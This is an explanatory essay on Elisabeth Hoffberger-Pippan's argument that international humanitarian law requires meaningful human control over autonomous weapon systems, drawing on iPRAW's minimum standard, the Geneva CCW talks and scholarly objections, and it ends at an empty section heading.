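# Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan on meaningful human control over autonomous weapon systems

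## Who Hoffberger-Pippan is and what the dispute over human control is about

Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan is an international lawyer who works on new weapons technology and arms control. Much of her writing concerns autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human help. She argues that states already have a legal duty to keep people in control of such weapons. She derives this duty from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties to an armed conflict may fight. In her view, the amount and kind of control required depend on the weapon and how it is used. Governments have debated the matter at the United Nations since 2014, largely in terms of "meaningful human control", a phrase that has wide support but no agreed definition.

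Hoffberger-Pippan wrote her doctoral thesis at the University of Linz on less-lethal weapons under international law, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2021. According to her staff page at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF), *Dr Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, she taught and did research at Linz until 2020, then moved to the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) in Berlin. There she worked for the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), which she headed from October 2021. She spent part of 2022 in the Austrian foreign ministry's department for human rights and minority issues, and joined PRIF in 2023. European Forum Alpbach's 2025 speaker entry, *Elisabeth Hoffberger-Pippan*, still lists PRIF as her employer.

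Hoffberger-Pippan is the sole author of three texts on autonomous weapons: a 2021 article in the Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law, a 2021 review of a book by the Italian lawyer Daniele Amoroso, and a 2022 essay that approaches algorithmic decisions through Kant. Of the texts she wrote with colleagues, the most useful for the basic terms is a German policy paper by Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*. She also wrote the part on law in a more recent compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, in which each author signed a separate part.

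### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Dahlmann and colleagues take this wording from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The definition depends only on two "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. It therefore covers a gun that opens fire on whatever its radar classes as an incoming rocket, however simple its software, but not a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself if a pilot chooses the target and fires.

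The definition therefore covers equipment that armed forces already have, such as close-range defence systems that shoot down approaching missiles automatically. The three authors name the German air defence system MANTIS as an example. They conclude that in many situations MANTIS is under sufficient human control even in the mode in which nobody intervenes, because with weapons of this sort a person has fixed the type of target clearly enough beforehand and the weapon can operate only in a very narrow context.

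Their terminology is inconsistent here. Directly after the ICRC's definition, they restate it as a weapon "without human control" in the critical functions, and on that reading MANTIS could hardly be both autonomous and sufficiently controlled. In *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), iPRAW itself used a narrower definition, in which lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons without *sufficient* human control over the selection and engagement of targets. A ban on autonomous weapons in the broad sense would include MANTIS, while a ban in the narrow sense would exclude it but could not be applied without first settling how much control is enough.

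### Why the human role became the thing to regulate

Earlier weapons agreements usually focused on a particular kind of object. Cluster munitions, for example, which scatter smaller bombs over an area, have physical features that a treaty can describe and prohibit. Dahlmann and colleagues think this method fails for autonomy, because autonomous functions can appear on very different platforms and in distributed systems, where sensor, software and missile may be in separate places. A proposed ban failed to win a majority in the German parliament, partly because several parliamentary groups complained that nobody had defined what it would prohibit. iPRAW likewise found that export control regimes built around hardware cannot cope with the software and other components that make machine autonomy possible.

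The three authors also reject regulating the underlying technology, most obviously artificial intelligence (AI), instead of the weapon. The technology will change, so a ban tied to today's methods would soon be outdated, and "AI" is itself a vague term. Thomas Reinhold, who wrote the technical part of the 2025 compendium, similarly notes there that definitions of AI differ because people understand intelligence differently. AI is also only one of the things that make autonomous weapons possible, as iPRAW pointed out, so a rule about AI would miss autonomous weapons that don't use it.

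Another reason is that a force may lose control gradually. Dahlmann and her co-authors warn that this can happen when it combines assistance systems that are harmless individually with a few automated steps in target selection. No single component would look like a forbidden weapon. They argue that the legal and ethical assessment of a weapon depends mainly on the influence people have when they use it, so the rule should address that influence directly.

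They acknowledge that this is an unusual kind of arms control. It sets rules for a military decision process, whereas older agreements limited the number or range of a weapon. It is also likely to be harder to verify, because inspectors can count launchers but cannot see from outside whether an officer understood what a system was about to attack.

Regulation could also depend partly on what a weapon attacks, rather than only on the human role. Alexander Blanchard, who wrote the section on ethics in Reinhold and colleagues, notes that the ICRC's 2021 position rules out autonomous weapons that target people, on grounds of human dignity. This rule needs no definition of a platform or of AI. But it doesn't cover weapons aimed at vehicles, missiles or buildings, where civilians may still be nearby, so the question of human control remains for those weapons.

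### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a non-governmental organisation in London that belongs to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The group shares its name with a treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, explained the reasoning to diplomats in a briefing paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016). They start from the premises that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

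The second premise also applies to systems that are not autonomous weapons. Reinhold describes The Gospel, a program Israel has used in Gaza, which gathers and analyses surveillance data to preselect military targets. Such software supports a decision but leaves the attack to people, so it is not an AWS by itself. Yet if an officer merely confirmed its proposals, Roff and Moyes would say that people no longer had control. In her 2025 text, Hoffberger-Pippan reports that lawyers disagree on whether the duty to review new weapons covers decision-support systems.

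Roff and Moyes left the word "meaningful" open on purpose. They write that it mainly indicates that states still have to define the concept together. They list several questions to negotiate: whether people must control the technology itself or the wider situation in which a force uses it, how far engineers can program control into a machine, and whether existing military practice, with its own limits on human control, should set the standard. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks.

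The two authors argue that human control increases when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, and when its users have accurate information about the result they want, how the system works and the environment it will operate in. They add that someone must act in time and be able to intervene in time, and that someone must answer for the outcome. They apply these requirements across the design of a weapon, its use in an attack and the accountability process afterwards.

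Critics replied that the demand goes too far, since commanders already receive much of their information filtered and automatically processed. Dahlmann and colleagues acknowledge this automation but argue that it calls for a more differentiated picture of control and does not count against the idea. This seems right, but someone still has to specify how much filtering is compatible with control.

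The United States raises another objection and prefers to speak of appropriate human "judgment". American delegates took "control" to mean direct manual intervention, which could hinder an operation, and argued that autonomous functions may carry out a commander's intention more effectively. The two sides disagree partly because they use "control" differently. As the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has stressed, meaningful human control never meant direct physical control, and Moyes's earliest version did not ask for it. Processes and rules that people create and supervise can also count as control.

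In her part of Reinhold and colleagues, Hoffberger-Pippan examines the political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and that 52 states had endorsed when she wrote. One of its principles is to have "safeguards" against failure, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that misbehaves. She reads this as the possible start of a shift away from "meaningful human control", and she finds the newer word more tangible as guidance. But safeguards against malfunction do not help when a weapon works as its makers intended and its user has no idea what it will hit. "Meaningful human control" is also still in use, and according to the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), it gained considerable ground in the views that states submitted for a report of the UN Secretary-General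 in 2024.

### The law and the Geneva talks

Three duties under IHL apply to every attack. *Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. *Precautions* require the parties to take constant care to spare civilians, and to break off an attack if the target turns out not to be military.

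These duties appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977. Hoffberger-Pippan points out in the 2025 compendium that they are also customary law, so they bind states outside the treaty too, and apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. She gives precautions a particularly central role for military AI, because the duty of constant care extends to collecting intelligence and managing data in support of combat. The duty to review new weapons is in Article 36 of the same Protocol, but on the prevailing view it binds only the states that have joined the treaty.

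None of the three duties mentions human control. When Dahlmann and colleagues wrote in 2021, no treaty required it, although states had discussed the principle in connection with chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. Anyone who argues that the obligation already exists must derive it from other rules, as Hoffberger-Pippan does.

The main forum for the subject is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty to which states add protocols restricting or banning particular weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. CCW states held a first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in 2014, and Reinhold and colleagues date the rise of "meaningful human control" as possible common ground to that meeting. In 2016 the states set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the subject since 2017. Every CCW state belongs to the group, and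 delegations such as Germany's consist of officials from foreign and defence ministries.

Blanchard helps to explain the phrase's importance by noting that the GGE's mandate directs delegations to legal, military and technological expertise and leaves out ethics. "Human control" became a stand-in for moral objections that had no proper place on the agenda. Delegates who agree on the words may therefore have different worries, some about breaches of IHL and others about the dignity of the person whom a machine kills.

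In 2019 the CCW states agreed on eleven guiding principles that are not legally binding. The principles affirmed the importance of "human-machine interaction", a term broad enough to cover both the American "judgment" and the "control" that other delegations prefer. Principle (b) holds that "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a normative model of meaningful human control over weapons systems* that the international consensus goes no further than this, and that even supporters of meaningful human control disagree about its content.

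iPRAW tried to supply some of that content. It began in March 2017 as an independent group of experts from several countries, with backgrounds in engineering, natural science, law, ethics, political science and military analysis, and it was to run until June 2022. SWP organised the panel and the German Federal Foreign Office paid for it. The same ministry leads Germany's delegation to the GGE, which is worth knowing, although iPRAW stated that its findings did not reflect the position of the German or any other government.

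The panel's members met in confidence, aimed for consensus and published recommendations they had agreed on. Its reports present the group's position, so they are poor evidence of what any one member thinks. PRIF lists two of them among Hoffberger-Pippan's publications but names iPRAW as the author. Four other members supplied the research on individual countries for one of the two, the 2021 survey of national regulations.

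### Two questions about control

Hoffberger-Pippan separates two questions that people tend to conflate when they discuss "meaningful human control." The first is whether international law requires human control over weapons at all. She calls this general duty, which would apply to every autonomous weapon, control *in abstracto*. The second is what control consists of in a particular case, such as what an operator has to know and whether that person must be able to stop an attack. This is control *in concreto*, and its form can vary from weapon to weapon without changing the general duty.

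A government can thus accept the principle and still resist every attempt to define it in detail. Dahlmann and colleagues report that Russia took roughly this position in the GGE, calling human control indispensable but wanting each state to work out the details for itself.

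## Does humanitarian law already require human control?

Hoffberger-Pippan argues that existing IHL requires human control over autonomous weapon systems, whatever form that control takes in a given case. She makes this argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Human Control: Politically Desired or also Legally Required?*, a 2021 article in the Max Planck Yearbook of United Nations Law.

The policy paper she wrote with two colleagues in the same year is more cautious. Dahlmann and colleagues concede that no treaty contains the duty, but hold that it can be derived from IHL "at least indirectly". The two statements are compatible, since a duty that follows from other rules is as binding as those rules are. But it matters whether the duty is indirect. If a commander must keep people in control only because the attack would otherwise break the rules that protect civilians, a machine that could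 comply with those rules unaided would remove the need for control. If control is an obligation in its own right, it applies even to a commander who uses such a machine.

### What the three rules require of an attacker

The joint paper's derivation starts from the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. To obey them, an attacker must work out what the weapon is aimed at, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and stay ready to stop the attack. The paper states proportionality more strictly than the First Additional Protocol does, since it requires the advantage to outweigh the harm.

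All of these judgments depend on the particular scene, which can change. Dahlmann and colleagues doubt that autonomous weapons could meet the requirements in many scenarios, because legal weighing in a changing situation requires an understanding of context that machines lack. They think machines could help by collecting and preparing data for the people who decide. Their doubt is partly about technology, and AI has improved so much since they wrote in 2021 that a flat statement about what machines cannot understand needs to be checked for each rule.

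The argument that humanitarian law already requires human control is weakest for distinction. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, points out that much of the fighting between regular armies is aimed at equipment, so a weapon mostly has to recognise objects such as tanks or ammunition depots. A missile that homes in on radar signals does this predictably. Where soldiers wear uniforms, a weapon has to match clothing to a uniform about as well as a soldier would, and Wood holds that machines can already do so. A weapon may also be able to recognise surrender without reading someone's intentions, because the Protocol protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender, and raised hands or a white flag are visible patterns.

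The wounded are a more difficult case. The Protocol protects those whom an attacker should recognise as out of action, and Wood argues that this depends on what the attacker can know. Soldiers clearing a trench can often see who is helpless, whereas a helicopter crew often cannot, and the law judges each on the information reasonably available to them. Poor sight alone does not make a weapon unlawful. This comparison gives less support to autonomous weapons when a force could have sent someone who sees better, because the duty of precautions also covers the choice of weapon. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2026) warns that autonomous weapons directed at people endanger wounded, sick and surrendering fighters, and may lead to breaches of the ban on "no quarter", meaning fighting so as to leave no survivors.

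Wood concludes that distinction governs how people use weapons and cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future systems. In one example, an attacking force releases an anti-tank weapon in an area where civilians operate heavy construction vehicles, some of which the weapon may misidentify as tanks. Whether its use is lawful depends on how many civilians are likely to be there, what other weapons are available and how much the enemy armour matters. Someone has to judge that before launch, and Wood expects the attacking force to do it. Wood therefore rejects a ban on these grounds but still relies on a human decision, so this position is closer to Hoffberger-Pippan's general duty than it first appears.

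The proportionality rule gives her argument firmer support. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, opposes any fixed rule that reserves legal assessments to people, but reports near universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI is not sophisticated enough for the value judgments involved. A weapon also has far less processing capacity than a headquarters. Estimating the civilian harm from a strike requires knowing the target and its surroundings, and the user of an AWS does not know these at launch because the weapon has not yet chosen a target.

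Sari sees three ways to deal with this. The weapon can send its sensor data to people who make the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, with the difficulties just described. Or its makers can program it to disengage whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which avoids the assessment but makes the weapon much less useful. For now, then, proportionality creates a practical need for human judgment wherever civilians may be nearby, but it does not outlaw autonomous weapons as such. Amoroso reaches the same conclusion in his book, and Hoffberger-Pippan reports it in her review without disagreeing.

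The duty to break off a mistaken attack gives her argument less support. A missile that detects a civilian vehicle and turns away complies with the duty even if nobody is supervising it. The duty requires human supervision only where a force cannot rely on the sensors to detect the mistake.

### Whether the law reserves the decision to people

Even if machines cannot yet apply these rules well, the law does not necessarily require a person to apply them. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that the rules on precautions prescribe an analysis but do not require human judgment. Weapons may one day complete that analysis at least as well as people do. Jensen quotes the lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on human beings as a product of its history. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol in the 1970s knew only human attackers, so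 they wrote the rules for them.

The ICRC takes the opposite view. In the October 2025 version of its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, it headed a section "IHL requirement for context-specific human assessments". In the version published in 2026, which Sari quotes, the ICRC writes that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". It accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks. But because an AWS acts without intervention after launch, the ICRC concludes that users must assess beforehand the legality of every strike the weapon might carry out in the whole area and period of its operation.

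Sari tests this position against the duty in Article 57 of the Protocol to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. Sari takes verification to involve gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was classified. The last step concerns one specific object, so knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. When the weapon finds its own target after launch, the user cannot have finished verifying the target at launch.

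If only people may make the legal determinations, and they cannot complete them before the weapon has found a target, nobody could use an autonomous weapon lawfully. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari thinks they must therefore give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

This is less of a problem for Hoffberger-Pippan. She and her co-authors accept that an air defence system such as MANTIS can be under sufficient human control even if nobody approves each shot, so they cannot believe that a person must classify every incoming rocket. But then her general duty forbids rather little by itself. It is close to the view that people and machines may divide the work in any way that secures compliance with the law, which is the reading that remains after Sari rejects the ICRC's.

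Sari leaves more room for human involvement than Jensen does. On Sari's reading, "everything feasible" normally obliges an attacker to involve people if that is feasible and they could verify a target with more confidence than the machine. The obligation ends where involving them would slow the attack so much that the disadvantages clearly outweigh the added protection, provided the machine can verify targets well enough. This is the strongest argument from the Protocol's text for a duty of human control, but the duty is conditional and applies in fewer cases as machines improve.

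Customary law could in principle supply what the text lacks, but this would need a consistent practice among states that regard themselves as bound, and Jensen found in 2020 that states' views on human involvement varied widely. The GGE's draft text of June 2026 states that human judgment and control are needed to uphold compliance with international law. According to Sari, however, the group's chair has described this as a notion specific to autonomous weapons, not an obligation under existing IHL, and some delegations object that it reflects no clear existing rule. The chair's description does not decide what the law is, but it is evidence against the view that the obligation was already in force in 2021.

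### Software as a human decision

Another objection is that people must be in control, but with autonomous weapons they already are. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog that does not state the organisation's own position, grew out of a 2018 round table in Melbourne. It argues that because people write a weapon's software, the software carries out a decision process that they defined. On this view, the real choice is between a decision that someone makes live, during the attack, and one that someone made in advance, in more general terms.

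Hoffberger-Pippan can accept this, because the joint paper does not equate control with steering by hand. But the argument is too broad. If writing the software were enough, every weapon that worked as designed would be under human control, even one that its user released over a city for a month. The post sets a higher standard for *meaningful* control, which requires whatever human or technical measures ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law. According to the post, this may require a good deal of direct human involvement in some circumstances.

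Programmers can provide only for the kinds of situation they have thought of, so the doubt about changing situations remains. Machine learning adds to that doubt. In the comments on the post, a reader questioned how the original programmers could control what a weapon learned later. The reply was that developers would have to limit what the weapon could learn and test those limits in advance. It remained an open question whether a weapon needs a new legal review each time it learns significant new behaviour.

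### Responsibility and foresight

Dahlmann and colleagues also argue from responsibility. Many writers fear a gap in which a weapon kills unlawfully and nobody is answerable. Others reply that commanders are always responsible for the lawfulness of any weapon they order into use, autonomous or not. The paper calls this command responsibility, although in criminal law that term usually means a commander's failure to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes. Dahlmann and colleagues answer that holding commanders responsible makes sense only if they could foresee the weapon's effects.

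In her review of Amoroso's book, Hoffberger-Pippan writes that foresight is difficult because many people take part in designing, buying and deploying an autonomous weapon, and because nobody can follow how some AI systems get from an input to an output. The International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. It will be very hard to prove that a developer wrote faulty software in order to commit a war crime, and the court does not convict people who merely accepted the risk that civilians would die. A state may still be responsible for the breach, since the general law of state responsibility does not require intent, although Amoroso cautions that the particular rule the state broke may require it.

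Beck and Barlag (2024), in *Humanity in war*, observe that somebody always activates the system, however autonomous it is, but that this person no longer has the same ability to control it. That supports the point about foresight, but the argument requires only foresight. An automatic weapon whose behaviour its user can predict exactly raises no special problem of responsibility, even if nobody can intervene. A commander who releases a weapon with wholly unpredictable effects may break the law at that moment, because the Protocol prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as it requires. There is therefore a strong legal case for predictable weapons and informed users. This is part of human control, though it does not require a person to choose each target.

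### Dignity and the Martens Clause

Unlike the arguments so far, dignity could support a duty that does not depend on what happens in an attack. Dahlmann and colleagues give weight to the view that a decision as grave as a military strike should always burden some person's conscience, and that the target must not become an arbitrary data point. They call this position deontological, meaning that it judges an act by whether it respects certain duties and not only by its results. A utilitarian would ask whether autonomous weapons produced better results, and could accept a violation of dignity that saved many lives. Dahlmann and colleagues infer that such weapons are probably not an option for the German armed forces, but only if one takes the deontological side, as German courts often do, and assumes that too much automation in choosing targets violates dignity.

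The second assumption is the contested one. It comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. German lawyers turned this into the "object formula", under which the state may not treat anyone as a mere object. In her review, Hoffberger-Pippan mentions that the Federal Constitutional Court applied the formula in 2006. The court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners, because this would treat the innocent people on board as objects. But it did not extend this reasoning to the hijackers, who had chosen to create the danger. Enemy soldiers are not criminals like hijackers, but they too pose a threat, so the judgment does not show that letting a machine select them for a lawful attack violates their dignity.

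*Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) finds it unclear that autonomous weapons violate dignity more seriously than other weapons do, and suggests that precise weapons that kill instantly might even be preferable. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, adds that the concept of dignity is disputed and hard to turn into a workable test. Ulgen (2020), by contrast, argues in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons* that replacing human combatants with such weapons debases human life, and finds Kantian dignity in international case law as part of the "elementary considerations of humanity".

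Hoffberger-Pippan returned to Kant in an essay of her own, *Rethinking Norms in Times of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022). She observes that various states and researchers justify human control on deontological grounds more than utilitarian ones, and traces this largely to Kant's idea of dignity. She also expects weapons with AI to leave the core of international law intact, with human agency preserved. Kant's influence on the debate helps to explain why delegates find human control attractive, but it does not show that they have accepted it as law.

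The Martens Clause might turn the moral claim into a legal one. The Russian diplomat Friedrich Martens proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899, and the First Additional Protocol contains a modern version. It keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about what this adds. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that customary law still applies where treaties are silent. On a middle reading, humanity and public conscience guide the interpretation of unclear rules. On the broadest reading, they are themselves sources of law and could prohibit a weapon directly.

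The joint paper does not mention the clause, so this part of the case is Hoffberger-Pippan's own. In the review she endorses Amoroso's view that the clause is more than an expression of ethics. She is convinced by his argument that dignity requires people to keep agency over targeting decisions, though how much and in what form remains unclear. She also describes dignity as arguably a legal norm that shapes the interpretation of other norms, which fits the middle reading best.

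She cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. The judges affirmed that the clause still applied but did not derive a complete ban on nuclear weapons from it. The clause is a good answer to the argument that a weapon must be lawful because no treaty mentions it, but it is not enough to establish a positive duty of human control.

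Her two arguments that the law already requires human control are also in some tension. The Martens clause is for cases that treaties do not cover, while deriving the requirement from distinction, proportionality and precautions assumes that treaties cover this one. She can avoid the tension by using the clause to interpret those rules where they do not specify who must decide. But that works only if the principles of humanity require a human decision, which the critics of the dignity argument deny.

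### Machines that keep the rules better than people

Supporters argue that autonomous weapons could harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. If that is true, the argument from the three rules would count against human control, since an attacker who must spare civilians as far as feasible might have to choose these weapons over soldiers.

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose fully autonomous weapons even while accepting, for the sake of argument, that machines may follow IHL more closely than people. IHL permits force against lawful targets but does not require it, so a soldier may choose not to shoot an enemy even when shooting would be legal. Shany and Shereshevsky regard this freedom as fundamental to human dignity and to humanity in warfare. They fear that an autonomous weapon would systematically use as much force as the law allows.

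A commander could program the weapon with limits stricter than the law's. That would save some lives, but it would not allow the weapon to spare a person for a reason nobody had foreseen. The harder problem is that the law can let soldiers hold fire without requiring an attacker to keep someone present who might do so. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves call meaningful human control a new and potentially revolutionary requirement. They find some support for it in the general principles of IHL and more in human rights law.

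In combat, IHL usually takes precedence over human rights law because it is more specific. The two authors argue that human rights law could take precedence instead for humanitarian concerns that nobody anticipated when states codified IHL. The case for human control is easier to make in policing, where, as the ICRC points out, human rights law allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. In war, a duty to keep even a flawless machine under human control depends on extending human rights law in this way, or on a reading of dignity that states have not yet accepted as binding.

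## How much control, and of what kind: four weapons compared

Even if the law requires human control, a commander still has to know what that means for a particular weapon. Dahlmann and colleagues adopt a minimum standard from iPRAW and name three factors that determine what form control should take in a given operation.

### iPRAW's minimum standard

Hoffberger-Pippan adopted the standard from iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* (2019), which the panel published while she was still at the University of Linz. The standard builds on the ICRC's view that the last human decision should be fairly close in time and place to the weapon's effect, and that users should be able to predict what the weapon will do. iPRAW therefore requires that at least one person understand the situation and be able to intervene.

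In a statement to the GGE, iPRAW said that the operator has to monitor the surroundings and the state of the weapon. The surroundings matter because civilians may enter the area, or a combatant may surrender or be wounded. Monitoring the weapon lets the operator notice a malfunction or a hack before it does serious harm. Operators do not need to understand the software, but the design and the interface must let them see why the system produced a particular result. If something fails, the system must stop using force at once and make clear what the operator has to do.

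Both requirements apply to the weapon's design and to its use. Engineers must build the weapon so that someone can understand and stop it (*control by design*), and its operators must be able to do both under the conditions of the mission (*control in use*). A stop button meets the design requirement, but it is useless if the radio link fails or the operator has too many screens to watch. In a working paper for the GGE, the ICRC (2019) listed what a supervisor needs: situational awareness, a means of intervening and enough time to do it.

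### Three factors that depend on one another

Dahlmann and colleagues describe an operation by the limits on the attack (such as the permitted target and the time frame), the target's surroundings, and the interaction between person and machine. In their example, a weapon operates for days over a large area where an attack on a lawful target could also harm civilians. The interaction then has to be quite close so that the people in charge can respond to unforeseen events and revise their legal assessment. By the same logic, a force that wants looser supervision has to restrict the operation in another way, for instance by limiting the search to ten minutes or choosing a place without civilians.

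The factors match three types of control measure that Boulanin, Davison and colleagues had proposed in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Each type reduces or compensates for the user's uncertainty about what the weapon will hit, when and where. The force also partly controls the surroundings, because it can keep civilians out of an area while the weapon is active. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2022), reports wide agreement that all three types place practical limits on autonomous weapons.

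iPRAW added a caution. Confining a weapon to a small area and a short time, which the panel called "boxed autonomy", can reduce the harm from unpredictable behaviour, but it does not make the weapon itself more predictable. A small box is therefore a good safeguard in an empty desert and a poor one around a school.

### The four weapons

Dahlmann and colleagues compare a weapon that shoots down missiles on the open sea with one that stops combatants from crossing a land border, and briefly apply the factors to MANTIS. The fourth case, from iPRAW's statement, is a system that intercepts incoming munitions and also fires back at their source. Neither text analyzes its cases in full. Italics in the table mark inferences that go beyond the sources.

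| Weapon | Limits on the attack | Surroundings | Interaction between person and machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANTIS | People fix the type of target in advance; *the system may stay on for long periods* | Very narrow setting; *airspace around a site that its users know* | In many settings nobody has to intervene; *someone must be able to switch it off* |
| Ship's missile defence | Incoming missiles only | Open sea; *few civilians, but some air and sea traffic* | Probably looser than at a land border; *supervision with the power to stop* |
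| Border weapon | Combatants who try to cross; *possibly active for months* | Land; *civilians may approach, and soldiers may surrender* | Closer than at sea; *a person approves each attack* |
| Interceptor that fires back | Incoming munitions, then whatever fired them | *Familiar airspace for the interception, an unknown place for the return fire* | Design and supervision for the interception; a person's legal judgment before the return fire |

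MANTIS protects a site against incoming shells and rockets. Its strict limits and simple surroundings make up for very little human interaction, so the authors consider it sufficiently controlled in many settings even when nobody intervenes. The authors do not mention it, but it also helps that a shell in flight cannot surrender and carries no civilians, so the legal judgments that machines make badly are seldom needed.

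This verdict appears to conflict with the minimum standard, under which someone must be able to intervene. The two are compatible if an operator watches MANTIS and could switch it off but does not approve individual shots. The authors do not say this explicitly, but it fits iPRAW's remark that design and continued supervision could secure meaningful human control over a system that only intercepts munitions. An incoming rocket may leave too little time for anything more, and Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019), acknowledge that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow. They suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. The operator of such a system can decide whether it stays on but has hardly any control over a single shot. If nobody could switch MANTIS off, it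 would fail the minimum standard however narrow the setting.

For the ship, Dahlmann and colleagues say only that it probably needs less close supervision than the border weapon. The likely reason is that few civilians are nearby and an incoming missile is easier to recognise than a hostile person. But airliners and merchant ships cross the open sea too, so the same weapon would need closer supervision near a busy strait. The supervisor also has to keep questioning the machine. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite cases where the American Patriot air defence system hit its own side as an example of automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily.

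At the land border, every factor is a reason for more human involvement. The targets are people, the weapon may stay in place for months, civilians may approach the border, and a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be surrendering. The authors ask for closer supervision but do not say whether someone must approve each shot. Requiring approval is the safer reading of the minimum standard, because an operator who can only cancel an attack has to notice the surrender before the weapon fires. Amoroso and Tamburrini require approval even for the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry robot in the demilitarised zone, where they assume there are no civilians. The robot reportedly has a fully autonomous mode, although it seems nobody has activated it yet.

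The system that fires back may need a different kind of control for each of its two functions, interception and return fire. It selects and attacks targets without human intervention in both, but interception concerns an object in the air, while return fire lands somewhere the operator may never have seen. The launcher may be next to a house, or its crew may have left. iPRAW therefore wants someone to understand the situation at the source and make a legal judgment before the system fires back. It concluded that attempts to separate automation from autonomy risk becoming a distraction, since the two functions are equally autonomous but still need different treatment. An army could meet iPRAW's demand by letting the system intercept on its own and locking the return fire until a person releases it, but a mobile launcher could escape during the delay.

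### When people exercise control

People can exercise control while they develop a weapon, plan an operation, select targets or carry out the attack. Dahlmann and colleagues want human influence on both the immediate selection of targets and earlier decisions. The balance between the stages differs among the four weapons. People exercise most of their control over MANTIS early, when they decide what it may shoot at. Control over the return fire must come late, because nobody knows where the source is until the enemy has fired.

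States disagree about how far early control can replace late control. The Dutch government has argued that commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini see some merit in this argument for targets that commanders have already located. They find it largely unhelpful for targets that turn up during the mission, especially if the weapon can circle for a long time while the situation on the ground changes.

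Dahlmann and colleagues warn that dividing control among many stages also makes it easier to lose gradually. Suppose one program detects vehicles, another ranks them by threat and a third proposes a weapon, and an officer then has thirty seconds to agree. Each program may be unobjectionable, but the officer who formally makes the decision has little left to decide.

The authors describe an American command concept that could develop in this direction. Joint All-Domain Command and Control combines data from all the armed services into a live picture, and uses AI to warn of threats and propose responses. In their view, it gives human decisions a far smaller part than existing command procedures do. Hoffberger-Pippan raises a related concern in her review of Amoroso's book, wishing Amoroso had said more about "systems-of-systems", in which linked weapons interact and speed up operations. Comparing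 individual weapons, as above, does not reveal this problem, because a reviewer would have to examine the whole chain from the first sensor to the shot.

Critics of the demand for meaningful human control point out that commanders already rely on machine-filtered information. Dahlmann and colleagues don't want to restrict such support as long as human understanding has enough weight when a force uses the weapon.

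iPRAW's standard makes "enough" somewhat more definite, since the operator must be able to see why the system produced its result. Amoroso and Tamburrini go further. They want operators to have access to the information behind a proposal and to receive reasons for it in terms that people can follow. They acknowledged in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not provide this, and concluded that weapons which fail the requirement are incompatible with meaningful human control.

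### "Control" and "appropriate human judgment"

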